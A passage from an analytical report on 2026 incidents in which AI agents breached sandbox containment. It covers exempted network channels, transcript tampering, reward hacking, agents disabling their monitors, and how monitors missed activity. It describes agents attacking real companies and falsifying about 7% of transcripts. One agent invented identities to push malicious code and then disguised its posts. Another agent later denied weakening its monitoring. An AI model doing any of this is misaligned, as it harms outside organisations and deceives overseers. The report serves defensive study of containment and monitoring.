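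**Signing.** A publisher uses a secret key to sign the hash of a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is safe or that the signer was the key's rightful owner. Signed login tokens have the same limit. When agents forged administrator tokens with Artifactory's stolen key, the server accepted them because their signatures were valid.

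The person checking must also know whose signature to expect. A check that required the signature of CyberGym's maintainers would have rejected the agents' image. The PyPI package had no earlier publisher, so Claude could have signed it with a new key and the signature would have been valid.

A **provenance record** identifies the source code a file was built from and describes how and where it was built. The system that built the file normally signs the record. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used framework, defines levels based largely on how hard the record is to forge. If someone steals a publisher's password and uploads a package from another computer, the record will be missing or will name the wrong build system. The record helps only if the installer checks it and knows what it should contain.

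A provenance record describes a package's origin, not its quality. If someone adds malicious code to the official source, the official system will build it and issue an accurate record. The record is also only as reliable as the build system, since an intruder who controls that system or its signing key may be able to obtain a valid record that gives a false history.

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often differ slightly because they include the time or process files in a varying order, so developers have to remove these differences first. Several people can then build the program independently and compare hashes. If one build machine has inserted something extra, its hash will not match the others.

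Comparing the files that several builders produce from the same source reduces the need to trust any one builder, which neither a signature nor a provenance record can do alone. But a match shows only that the file corresponds to the source, and malicious source code also produces matching files. If all the builders use the same corrupted compiler, as in Thompson's example, their files will match and contain the same hidden change.

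Kraishan writes that signing and provenance records are largely absent from the MCP ecosystem. Even if adopted, they would not cover servers that run on someone else's machine, because the user receives only the server's answers and has no file to check. About 36% of the version records in the registry list a remote address for such a server. The NSA recommends signing the MCP messages themselves and giving them expiry times. This would show that nobody had altered or replayed a message, but not that the server had acted properly on it.

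None of these checks would have caught the project files in Pillar's cases. Developers expect an agent to change those files, so a new hash would not look suspicious, and the files never pass through a publisher or a build system. Cohen and colleagues suggest recording whether the user, the downloaded repository or the agent created each file, and asking for approval when an agent writes one that other programs will run. A helper program could use the record to refuse the agent's files. The approval request may help less, because Claude Code's users approve nearly every prompt they see.

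## Logs, graders and monitors that are taken at their word

An agent can also affect the evidence that people use to supervise it. Most of that evidence is in a transcript, which lists the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A grader scores the finished work, and a monitor may read the transcript and raise an alarm. Operators create an exemption when they trust a record or score that the agent can influence. They also create one when they leave a whole class of work unmonitored because they think it is low-risk. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found such gaps in their own oversight.

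### Two statements about altered transcripts

Agents in the Hugging Face incident had a reason to falsify their transcripts, because they believed an automated scorer would read them. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied expressed a clear interest in tampering. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) contain entries showing a command or result that differs from the real one. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its AI classifiers missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board.

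OpenAI, on the other hand, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Agents altered about 7% of transcripts in places | No observed attempt affected the logs that matter for grading and monitoring |
| Records covered | Transcripts of agents that used the message board, July 7–13 | Logs that graders or monitors "ultimately see", not described further |
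| What it may miss | Subtle changes, and deletions that left no trace | Attempts that OpenAI did not observe |

Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received. But METR regards its transcripts as the real ones, and guesses that a scorer looking for cheating would have read the same kind of transcript. OpenAI may instead mean that agents never changed a log after the system had written it. METR also found no such case up to July 13. OpenAI doesn't explain which logs it means, so its statement is less reassuring than it sounds.

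The July runs were also a poor test of whether tampering could fool OpenAI's oversight, because neither the scorer nor a reasoning monitor was reading the transcripts at the time.

A transcript can be complete and unedited but still false, because the harness records whatever result the agent's machine returns. Some agents realised that they could edit or delete log files inside their own containers, but concluded, correctly in METR's view, that these files were not the main record. Keeping the main record outside the container protects it from such editing, but not from entries that are already false when they arrive.

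METR looked for subtler alterations and found none. It argues that obvious tests are a long way from tampering that hides itself, and that some half-successful attempts in between would probably have turned up. The argument is reasonable, but METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the search.

Agents made little effort to falsify their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. According to OpenAI, the reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive, so it is probably the most candid part of the July record. METR suggests that the agents may have been this open because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. A model rewarded or penalized for what it wrote there might learn to hide its plans.

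Anyone who relies on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning also relies on that reasoning having been kept out of training, which is harder than it sounds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations caused a fraction of the company's runs to train on reasoning by accident.

### Scores that shape the next model

A wrong score can do more harm than a false line in a log, because in training the score determines which behavior the model learns. OpenAI describes a task in which an agent had to recreate a software library it could only test from outside. The agent got access to the hidden original and copied it exactly. The copy earned a reward, so training reinforced the behavior. In another task, an agent had to set a post on a test website to a particular time, but the site had no way to do this. The agent took full control of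 the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward.

In both cases the score reflected the result, not how the agent reached it. ExploitGym's flags had the same weakness, because agents worked out how to compute them without attacking anything. METR also found that the scoring process read files on machines the agents had controlled, and that agents learned part of the command that started the process. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied, but a grader that depends on the agent's machine has the same problem as a transcript that does.

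Anthropic noticed a different kind of gaming in February 2026, while training Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

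To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that they could. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. It would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less.

Another language model simulated all the tools in these tests, and Anthropic picked the flawed environments on purpose. The experiment shows that misleading scores can produce this behavior. Anthropic suspects that they also contributed to the summer's incidents, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

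### Comparing records that different systems keep

Auditors can test a transcript by comparing it with a record that the agent could not write, such as a network log kept by equipment outside the sandbox. If the log shows a connection that nothing in the transcript explains, the transcript is incomplete or false. If the transcript shows a download and the log shows no traffic, the file may have come from a cache, or the download may never have happened.

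If traffic is encrypted, a network log may show only the destination, the time and the amount of data. A proxy makes it harder to tell who was responsible, because its outgoing connections carry its own address. At OpenAI, the shared credential also did not identify the agent behind a request.

The automated alarms that OpenAI describes, from the port-scanning alert in June to the July 19 alert about Artifactory's accounts, nevertheless came from infrastructure records. None depended on an agent's description of its own work.

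METR made a similar comparison when it traced messages on the board back to the transcripts. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Hugging Face's account also matched, as the transcripts show the agents losing access on July 13, when the company reported cutting them off.

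The message board was a less secure record than the transcripts. OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator access to the cluster that ran the server. METR saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and considers it unlikely that agents materially changed the copy. But METR had no transcripts from July 19, when deletion had become easier.

An append-only log is meant to prevent this uncertainty. It accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones. Many such logs also link their entries with cryptographic hashes. For each new entry, the system computes

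hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. A reviewer who has kept a copy of the latest hash somewhere else will then see that the two no longer match. Without that outside copy, an intruder who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, and nobody would notice.

A log of this kind that the agents could not access could have shown whether anyone deleted messages on July 19. It could also have preserved some of the activity missing from METR's transcripts, which had gaps partly because agents' containers reset. But the false entries in the 96 altered transcripts were false from the start, so the log would have preserved them unchanged, and exposing a well-made false entry requires checking it against a second source.

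The agents had a similar problem with each other, because anyone could post on the message board under any name. On July 13, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response. At least 19 agents then published keys for signing their messages, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. METR found one agent that seems to have accepted a signature without checking it and then acted on what it called "SIGNED" authorization.

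### Work that nobody was watching

Before the incident, OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it had focused them on its employees' use of coding agents and much less on research workloads such as training and evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports the company's claim that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only the "highest risk workloads." That is hard to reconcile with leaving out a test in which OpenAI switched off a model's hacking filters and told it to attack software. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier."

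Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company admits that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment as its one layer of defense. This may explain why live monitoring seemed unnecessary for most evaluations. People who expect a sandbox to hold see less need to watch what happens inside it, so they are slow to learn that it has failed.

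Random sampling is much better at catching common behavior than rare behavior. If k of a company's runs contain a problem and the company reviews a random share p of all its runs, the chance that it reviews at least one of the k is approximately 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 1% sample, the chance of catching a single bad run is 1%. The same sample would have had less than one chance in 100,000 of missing all of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board. The reviewer would still have had to recognize the problem, and a review after the run can't prevent harm during it.

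OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes limited internal use of another model, built for long tasks. Through closer observation, the company found new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. It paused access to the model, then used the failures to build new tests.

After the Hugging Face incident, both companies extended their monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced its expansion in August. The expanded program includes training and evaluation of OpenAI's frontier models, and the goal is to monitor reasoning in every workload where a model has tools. By late October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four automated layers, followed by a human response: probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewing model,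 an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic and tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

Anthropic built a classifier that checks a model's actions during a run. If the model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic added a modified version to its higher-risk training environments, designed to keep models from learning to evade it. It also extended its offline reviews, which happen after a run, to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced safeguards must now commit to continuously monitoring the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, using a monitor whose instructions state what the exercise permits.

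OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system, as it stood in August, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Stopping the run at that point would have prevented the breach. But OpenAI made the estimate itself after studying the incident, and it acknowledges that hindsight helped it find this type of behavior. It gives no false alarm rate, which matters because staff who receive too many alarms start to dismiss them.

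OpenAI also says that the filters on its public products would have flagged the models' output in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weaker evidence, because the tasks themselves required hacking. A filter that flags all hacking would not distinguish an agent doing its assigned task from one attacking another company.

### How far to believe a monitor

Even a monitor that covers everything may give a wrong verdict. OpenAI's earlier monitor, described in the post *How we monitor internal coding agents*, had flagged everything that employees reported independently, along with other behavior. In March 2026, a reader of the post called this "a pretty low bar" for testing the monitor and asked how it would do against attacks designed to evade it. Someone who appeared to work at OpenAI replied that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that the monitor would probably detect that thinking.

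The July transcripts partly support the reply, since agents planned their deceptions openly in their reasoning. But those agents were trying to fool a scorer that they thought would ignore that reasoning, so their openness is poor evidence of how an agent would behave if it expected a monitor to read everything.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside review for METR that found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before July 21. Agents can also interfere with monitors without an outside attacker. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it.

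One of METR's AI reviewers described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, but failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI reviewer to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board, though that approval came only from other agents. METR saw no sign that either reviewer was lying, but both had adopted the point of view of the agent they were supposed to judge.

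### From an alert to a stopped run

An alert does little unless someone who receives it can stop the run and is expected to do so. OpenAI's staff received an accurate alert on June 27 and let the evaluation continue. A different rule about when to stop a run might have changed that decision, but more monitoring would not have.

OpenAI has since set out such a rule. Its system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June the run continued by default. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

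The two half-hour limits could still let a run continue for about an hour. On July 11, agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server and posted its production credentials on the message board 26 minutes later. They ran their first command on Hugging Face's machines 11 hours after that. Stopping the agents an hour after the first extraction would therefore have prevented most of the intrusion, but not the posting of the credentials.

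Anthropic's classifier avoids this delay by blocking the action before it runs, but a false alarm then ends legitimate work before anyone has looked at it. Such mistakes could be common, because some security tests require a model to probe its surroundings. Anthropic does not say how often they occur.

Monitoring can also fail when people dismiss valid warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes treated valid warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to judge each one the monitors flagged. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

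Responsibility was also unclear at OpenAI. The company says the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A port scan is a familiar security problem, but a message board built by supposedly separate agents also raises questions about how the models were trained. OpenAI's revised plan is meant to specify which teams must join a response and who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

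Finally, responders need to know what is running and be able to stop it. OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym soon after investigating the July 19 alert. It reported that it had shut down the workloads of the research model's family by July 23, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version of the model that it had overlooked. In August the company was still developing tools to find and halt evaluations across all its systems. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a November 9 announcement of Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads."

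## How often the exemption is the cause

Exempted channels have failed in many products, but security researchers found most of those failures by looking for them. Cases in which agents exceeded their limits without an outside attacker are a useful starting point for learning how often exemptions cause trouble. The table lists ten such cases that became public in 2026. In only two of them, at OpenAI and Moonshot, the agent clearly got past its limits through an exemption.

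| Date | Case | Intended containment | What failed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic's early Opus 4.6, tested at Irregular | Test network with no internet | Machines in the network led to the internet | Mistaken opening, indirect route |
| Reported in April | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Sandbox that could reach a few services | The agent, told to escape, gained broad internet access | Unclear, probably a software flaw |
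| April or later | Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at Irregular | Test network with no internet | The agent's container was online | Mistaken opening |
| April or later | Anthropic's Mythos 5 at Irregular | Test network with no internet | Credentials in the exercise gave internet access | Mistaken opening, indirect route |
| April or later | Anthropic's research model at Irregular | Test network with no internet | Target machines were online | Mistaken opening, indirect route |
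| April–July | OpenAI's research network, including the Hugging Face attack | Internet access only through internal servers | Agents misused those servers | Exemption, plus software flaws |
| Disclosed August 4 | OpenAI models at Irregular | Test network with no internet | The network was online | Mistaken opening |
| Disclosed August 5 | Meta model at Irregular | Test network with no internet | The network was online | Mistaken opening |
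| July 25–28 | UK AI Security Institute | Virtual machines, and a prompt naming the permitted targets | Agents used open internet access against outsiders | Deliberate access |
| Reported by early August | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Allowlist | The list let the agent fetch answers from GitHub | Exemption |

### The evaluations at Irregular

Six of the ten cases come from hacking tests built by Irregular, a startup that assesses AI models for their developers before release. In each test, a model had to break into a machine belonging to an invented company and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told Claude in every prompt that it had no internet access. This was false, and Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew.

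Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, including the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth, from January. The first search had missed it, and staff came across the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

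Opus 4.7 did the most damage. The invented company in its test had nearly the same name as a real one, and in four runs the model found the real company's website and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In one run it also deleted a user's account.

Two of the other models searched for new targets after losing their own. The test environment shut down the research model's target after 24 hours, as configured. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped when it identified the company as real. In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it got into a stranger's machine and read one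 person's private information.

The models reached the internet in different ways. Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection. The research model went through the target machines, which it was supposed to contact and attack, and the early Opus 4.6 found the same route. Mythos 5 used credentials it found in the exercise. The last three cases resemble a transitive path, since the designers had permitted the first step and had not restricted what the models could reach from there. They are closer to mistakes than to exemptions, though, because nobody had decided that the machines should be online, and the tests were supposed to work without the internet.

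Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed that everything it attacked was simulated. It withdrew that description in September. When researchers showed each tool result from the PyPI run in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

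The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it first seemed. Anthropic replayed the run from that point many times, for up to ten actions each, and the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the model a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With that command available, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

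Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. In replays of key moments, the model acted against the real site about 69% of the time. Evidence that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the site and changed nothing. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. A clearer prompt might therefore have prevented the worst of the Irregular incidents even with the connection open.

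Anthropic nevertheless believes that none of the four would have happened if the test network had been isolated as intended. The open connection let the models reach real companies, which they then attacked because of the bias.

A second control would also have failed in the PyPI case. Anthropic tested an offline monitor, built to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behavior, on the old transcripts. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it treated the activity as permitted after the model repeatedly stated that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. This kind of exemption depends on belief, but it played no part in the incident because nobody was running the monitor on the test.

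### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident. OpenAI (2026) says that a model exploited a real website whose name matched an invented target, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI had also told its models that they were offline. According to OpenAI, the incident required only the mistaken connection and a basic weakness in the website, not a sophisticated escape.

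Less is public about Meta's case. Mann broke the story in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reporting that the model Muse Spark 1.1 breached a company and changed its internal systems. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) also names that model and dates Meta's disclosure to August 5. But Meta had not publicly confirmed which model it was, according to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page. Blunt Rochester asked Meta to explain the misconfiguration, provide a timeline and say whether anyone had been monitoring the test live.

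These may not be separate failures. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that all the later disclosures concern the issue Anthropic reported on July 30, and that it came from a single evaluation scenario. Irregular's staff had checked the invented company's name for conflicts but missed a little-known real domain. That explains the cases in which models mistook one company for another, but not all of Anthropic's, since Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The cases do share the unintended internet connection.

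Irregular also told the news site Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). The description is fair, because no model had to break the isolation to get online, but the models still entered companies' systems.

### Is trust in an evaluator an exemption?

Three developers relied on Irregular to keep its test network offline. If their trust in its configuration counts as an exemption, exemptions account for most of the entries in the table.

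There is a good case for counting it as a failure caused by the exemption, because the developers trusted Irregular's settings and mostly didn't question them. Anthropic says the measures that could have prevented the incidents include carefully checking every internet path before testing. Its own prompts presented the unverified assumption about the settings to the models as fact.

The trust also had practical reasons, as exemptions usually do. Outside evaluators offer independent assessments and more varied tests than a developer could build alone. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation and may run thousands of simulations in that time. A developer that inspected each environment first would use up some of those hours.

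The opposing argument starts from the premise that if everyone had done their jobs correctly, Irregular's network would have been offline, leaving the models no route to the internet. OpenAI's package proxy would still have been online, because its designers had connected it on purpose.

A broad definition would also make the claim about exemptions impossible to refute. Someone always trusts the person who configured a firewall to have done it properly. If that trust counts as an exemption, so does every misconfiguration, and the word no longer distinguishes one kind of failure from another. Misconfigurations and exemptions also need different repairs. Irregular says it had fixed the problem before the first public disclosure, and closing the connection did not remove anything the tests were meant to have.

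The second argument is the better basis for classification, so the table counts the Irregular cases as mistakes. But an outside evaluator still belongs in the trusted computing base because its errors can break the containment, so developers have reason to check its settings however the failure is classified. Anthropic says it will do more rigorous assurance work with the vendors it relies on. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with its customers, which suggests that the companies had not always understood the setup the same way. Anthropic calls the cause both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. In their accounts, neither company says which setting was wrong or who was supposed to check it.

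### Open internet on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in late July in which the internet connection was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

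Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

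Agents also used GitHub much as OpenAI's agents had used Artifactory. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

AISI noticed the activity on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live.

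The virtual machines worked, and no agent tried to break out of them or attack AISI's own systems. To protect everyone else, AISI had relied on the agents to stay within the task. It says the risk was acceptable with earlier models, but that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

Some of the prompts contained an error that made the challenge seem impossible within its scope. This probably encouraged agents to look outside that scope, as impossible tasks had at OpenAI and Irregular. But agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct, so the error doesn't fully explain their behavior.

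AISI's published prompt named the networks that agents were to attack and several systems that were out of scope. It also left a large gap, since by OpenAI's account AISI had not told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concludes from the prompt that the models seem to have found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. But permission to attack a simulated network is hard to read as permission to deceive a real software maintainer, and the agent's attempt to disguise its posts suggests that it expected objections. The incident also shows that clearer prompts may not be enough. Opus 4.7 might have left the real company alone if Anthropic had defined the scope, but AISI's agents had a defined scope and nine of Mythos 5's runs still went beyond it.

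The table calls this deliberate access because AISI did not restrict the agents' traffic to the internet. It could also be called an exemption, because AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, which makes the cyber tests an exception to its usual practice. AISI made the exception because agents needed software, which is also why OpenAI had a package proxy. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected".

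### An allowlist and a breakout

The incident at Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, is a simple example of an approved destination that allowed too much. ComplexDiscovery, a publication on legal technology and security, reports that an overly permissive allowlist let the company's Kimi K3 model retrieve a benchmark's answers from GitHub. It warns against treating the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot as one repeated failure, because different controls failed. The table supports that view, except that Anthropic and Meta had the same evaluator and much the same problem.

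The Claude Mythos Preview incident is harder to classify. Anthropic's system card for the model, published in April, describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version to escape from its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox was supposed to reach only a few chosen services. The model developed a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model also posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites.

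Since the model was following an instruction, the escape is better evidence of its ability than of its intentions. That reasoning does not apply to the posts. The escape probably involved a software flaw, but the published description does not specify where the flaw was. The case would count as an exemption, like that of OpenAI's proxy, if the flaw was in one of the permitted services, but not if it was in the software that isolated the sandbox.

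### What ten cases can support

The share of failures that involve an exemption depends heavily on how one counts:

| Way of counting | Exemptions | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Each case in the table separately | 2 | 10 |
| All the Irregular cases as one | 2 | 5 |
| Separately, with indirect routes at Irregular as exemptions | 5 | 10 |
| Separately, with all trust in Irregular's settings as an exemption | 8 | 10 |
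| The same, with AISI's exception for cyber tests | 9 | 10 |

Any of these figures is defensible, and professional cataloguers also group incidents differently. The OECD's incident monitor has a single entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models tested at Irregular, while the AI Incident Database gives Meta's case its own entry. The narrow definition seems best for the reasons given above. Its count of two in ten is too small to yield a useful percentage, but it is enough to reject the claim that exemptions explain nearly every failure, unless one stretches the definition to make the claim true.

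The cases are also not a random sample. Most became public within about three weeks in July and August, largely because one disclosure led to another. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's announcement and told Irregular what it had found on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. By then, the January incident had gone unnoticed for half a year. The cluster therefore reflects when companies looked for incidents, and the table omits companies that have not looked or have not published their findings.

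Searches may also be better at finding open connections than misused exemptions. The first stage of Anthropic's large scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, but an agent that misused an internal package server might leave only internal addresses in its transcript. Network filters also raise no alarm for traffic to an approved site, whereas AISI's agent drew attention by using Tor. The true share of cases caused by exemptions is therefore probably higher than the strict count indicates, but nobody knows by how much.

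Almost all the cases come from hacking tests in which the operators had reduced the models' safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But the behavior also occurs outside hacking. In simulated coding tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or crossing its sandbox's boundary, Mythos 5 attempted to cross it in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. These tests exaggerate the danger in ordinary work, where most tasks have a legitimate solution, but some turn out to be impossible, as in OpenAI's case of the missing spreadsheet files.

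The published rates are even harder to compare. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular reports fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and AISI reports one run in twelve. Much of the difference comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems, out of all runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it tried. AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the internet, including failed ones, in a single difficult challenge.

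Calculating a failure rate for exemptions would also require the number of runs in which an exempted channel was available and the agent did not misuse it, which no company has published. Nearly every sandbox has such a channel, so most failures will happen in a sandbox that has one, whatever the cause. Finding an exemption after an incident is therefore weak evidence that it was responsible, unless investigators can also show that the agent used the channel.

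## Listing the exemptions and tracing where they lead

Nearly every sandbox has exempted channels, so its operator needs to know what they are and what an agent could reach through them. An auditor can learn much of this from documents and configuration files before running any tests. Government standards have long required organisations to list the exceptions to their network rules, justify them and identify what they give access to. Most of these standards predate AI agents, but in May 2026 six government agencies published joint guidance that applies similar ideas to agents.

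### What to record about each exception

The usual starting point is a rule called "deny by default, allow by exception", listed as SC-7(5) in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote this catalogue of security measures for federal agencies, and many companies use it voluntarily. Under SC-7(5), an organisation blocks all inbound and outbound network traffic except connections that are "essential and approved", which it usually records in an allowlist. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* gives nearly the same wording from the previous revision, where the rule applied to systems whose failure would do moderate or serious harm.

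SC-7(5) does not require anyone to write down why an exception exists or when it should end. That requirement is in the neighbouring SC-7(4), which covers telecommunications services supplied from outside. For each exception to the traffic rules there, the organisation must:

- document the mission or business need and how long the need will last
- review the exception at an interval the organisation chooses
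- remove the exception when no explicit need supports it any longer.

An organisation that followed only the wording of SC-7(5) could therefore keep an allowlist for years without recording a reason for any entry. Auditors who expect a full register of exceptions are applying SC-7(4) beyond its wording, though this seems sensible.

A written reason lets people compare an exemption's purpose with what it permits. Amazon's reason for allowing name lookup in its "Sandbox" mode, for instance, covered only the names of its S3 storage service. In SC-7(4), NIST lists name lookup as an example of "control plane" traffic, which organisations must not exchange with outside networks without authorisation.

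However, a review that asks only whether an exemption is still needed ignores how capable the models have become. The UK AI Security Institute's agents still needed to download tools in July 2026, so such a review would have renewed their open internet access. It would also have approved OpenAI's package proxy, because agents still needed packages.

Other parts of the catalogue partly fill this gap. NIST asks organisations to consider new or increased threats when they let systems exchange information. It also says that a component should be at least as trustworthy as the trust other components place in it, and that a component made of several parts is no more trustworthy than its weakest part unless there is good evidence otherwise. An auditor applying this principle to a package proxy would have to consider its login service and the code that unpacks uploads, as well as the code that serves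 packages. But applying the principle strictly requires a way to measure trust and trustworthiness on the same scale, and NIST does not supply one.

### Drawing where the data goes

Auditors often draw a data-flow diagram to trace how one exception leads to another, which a register doesn't show because it is a list. The diagram has symbols for programs, data stores, and people or systems outside the auditor's control, with arrows for the data that moves between them. The auditor then adds trust boundaries, which are lines between parts with different authority or owners. For each arrow that crosses a boundary, the auditor asks what the receiving side assumes about the data and what would happen if that assumption were false.

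Data-flow diagrams can reveal exemptions that a network register would omit. In the Cursor cases, an agent wrote a file in the project folder, and a program outside the sandbox acted on it. Nothing crossed the network, so an allowlist would have no entry for this route. In the diagram, one arrow runs from the agent to the folder and another from the folder to the code editor, across the sandbox's boundary. The auditor still has to know that the editor reads the folder and include the editor in the diagram, even though it isn't part of the agent product.

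Logs also belong on the diagram, with arrows in from the agent whose activity they record and arrows out to the people or monitors that read them. NIST recommends keeping audit records on a physically separate system, so the log store lies outside the sandbox's boundary on the diagram, and no arrow lets the agent change or delete an entry.

### Zero trust and the space behind a checkpoint

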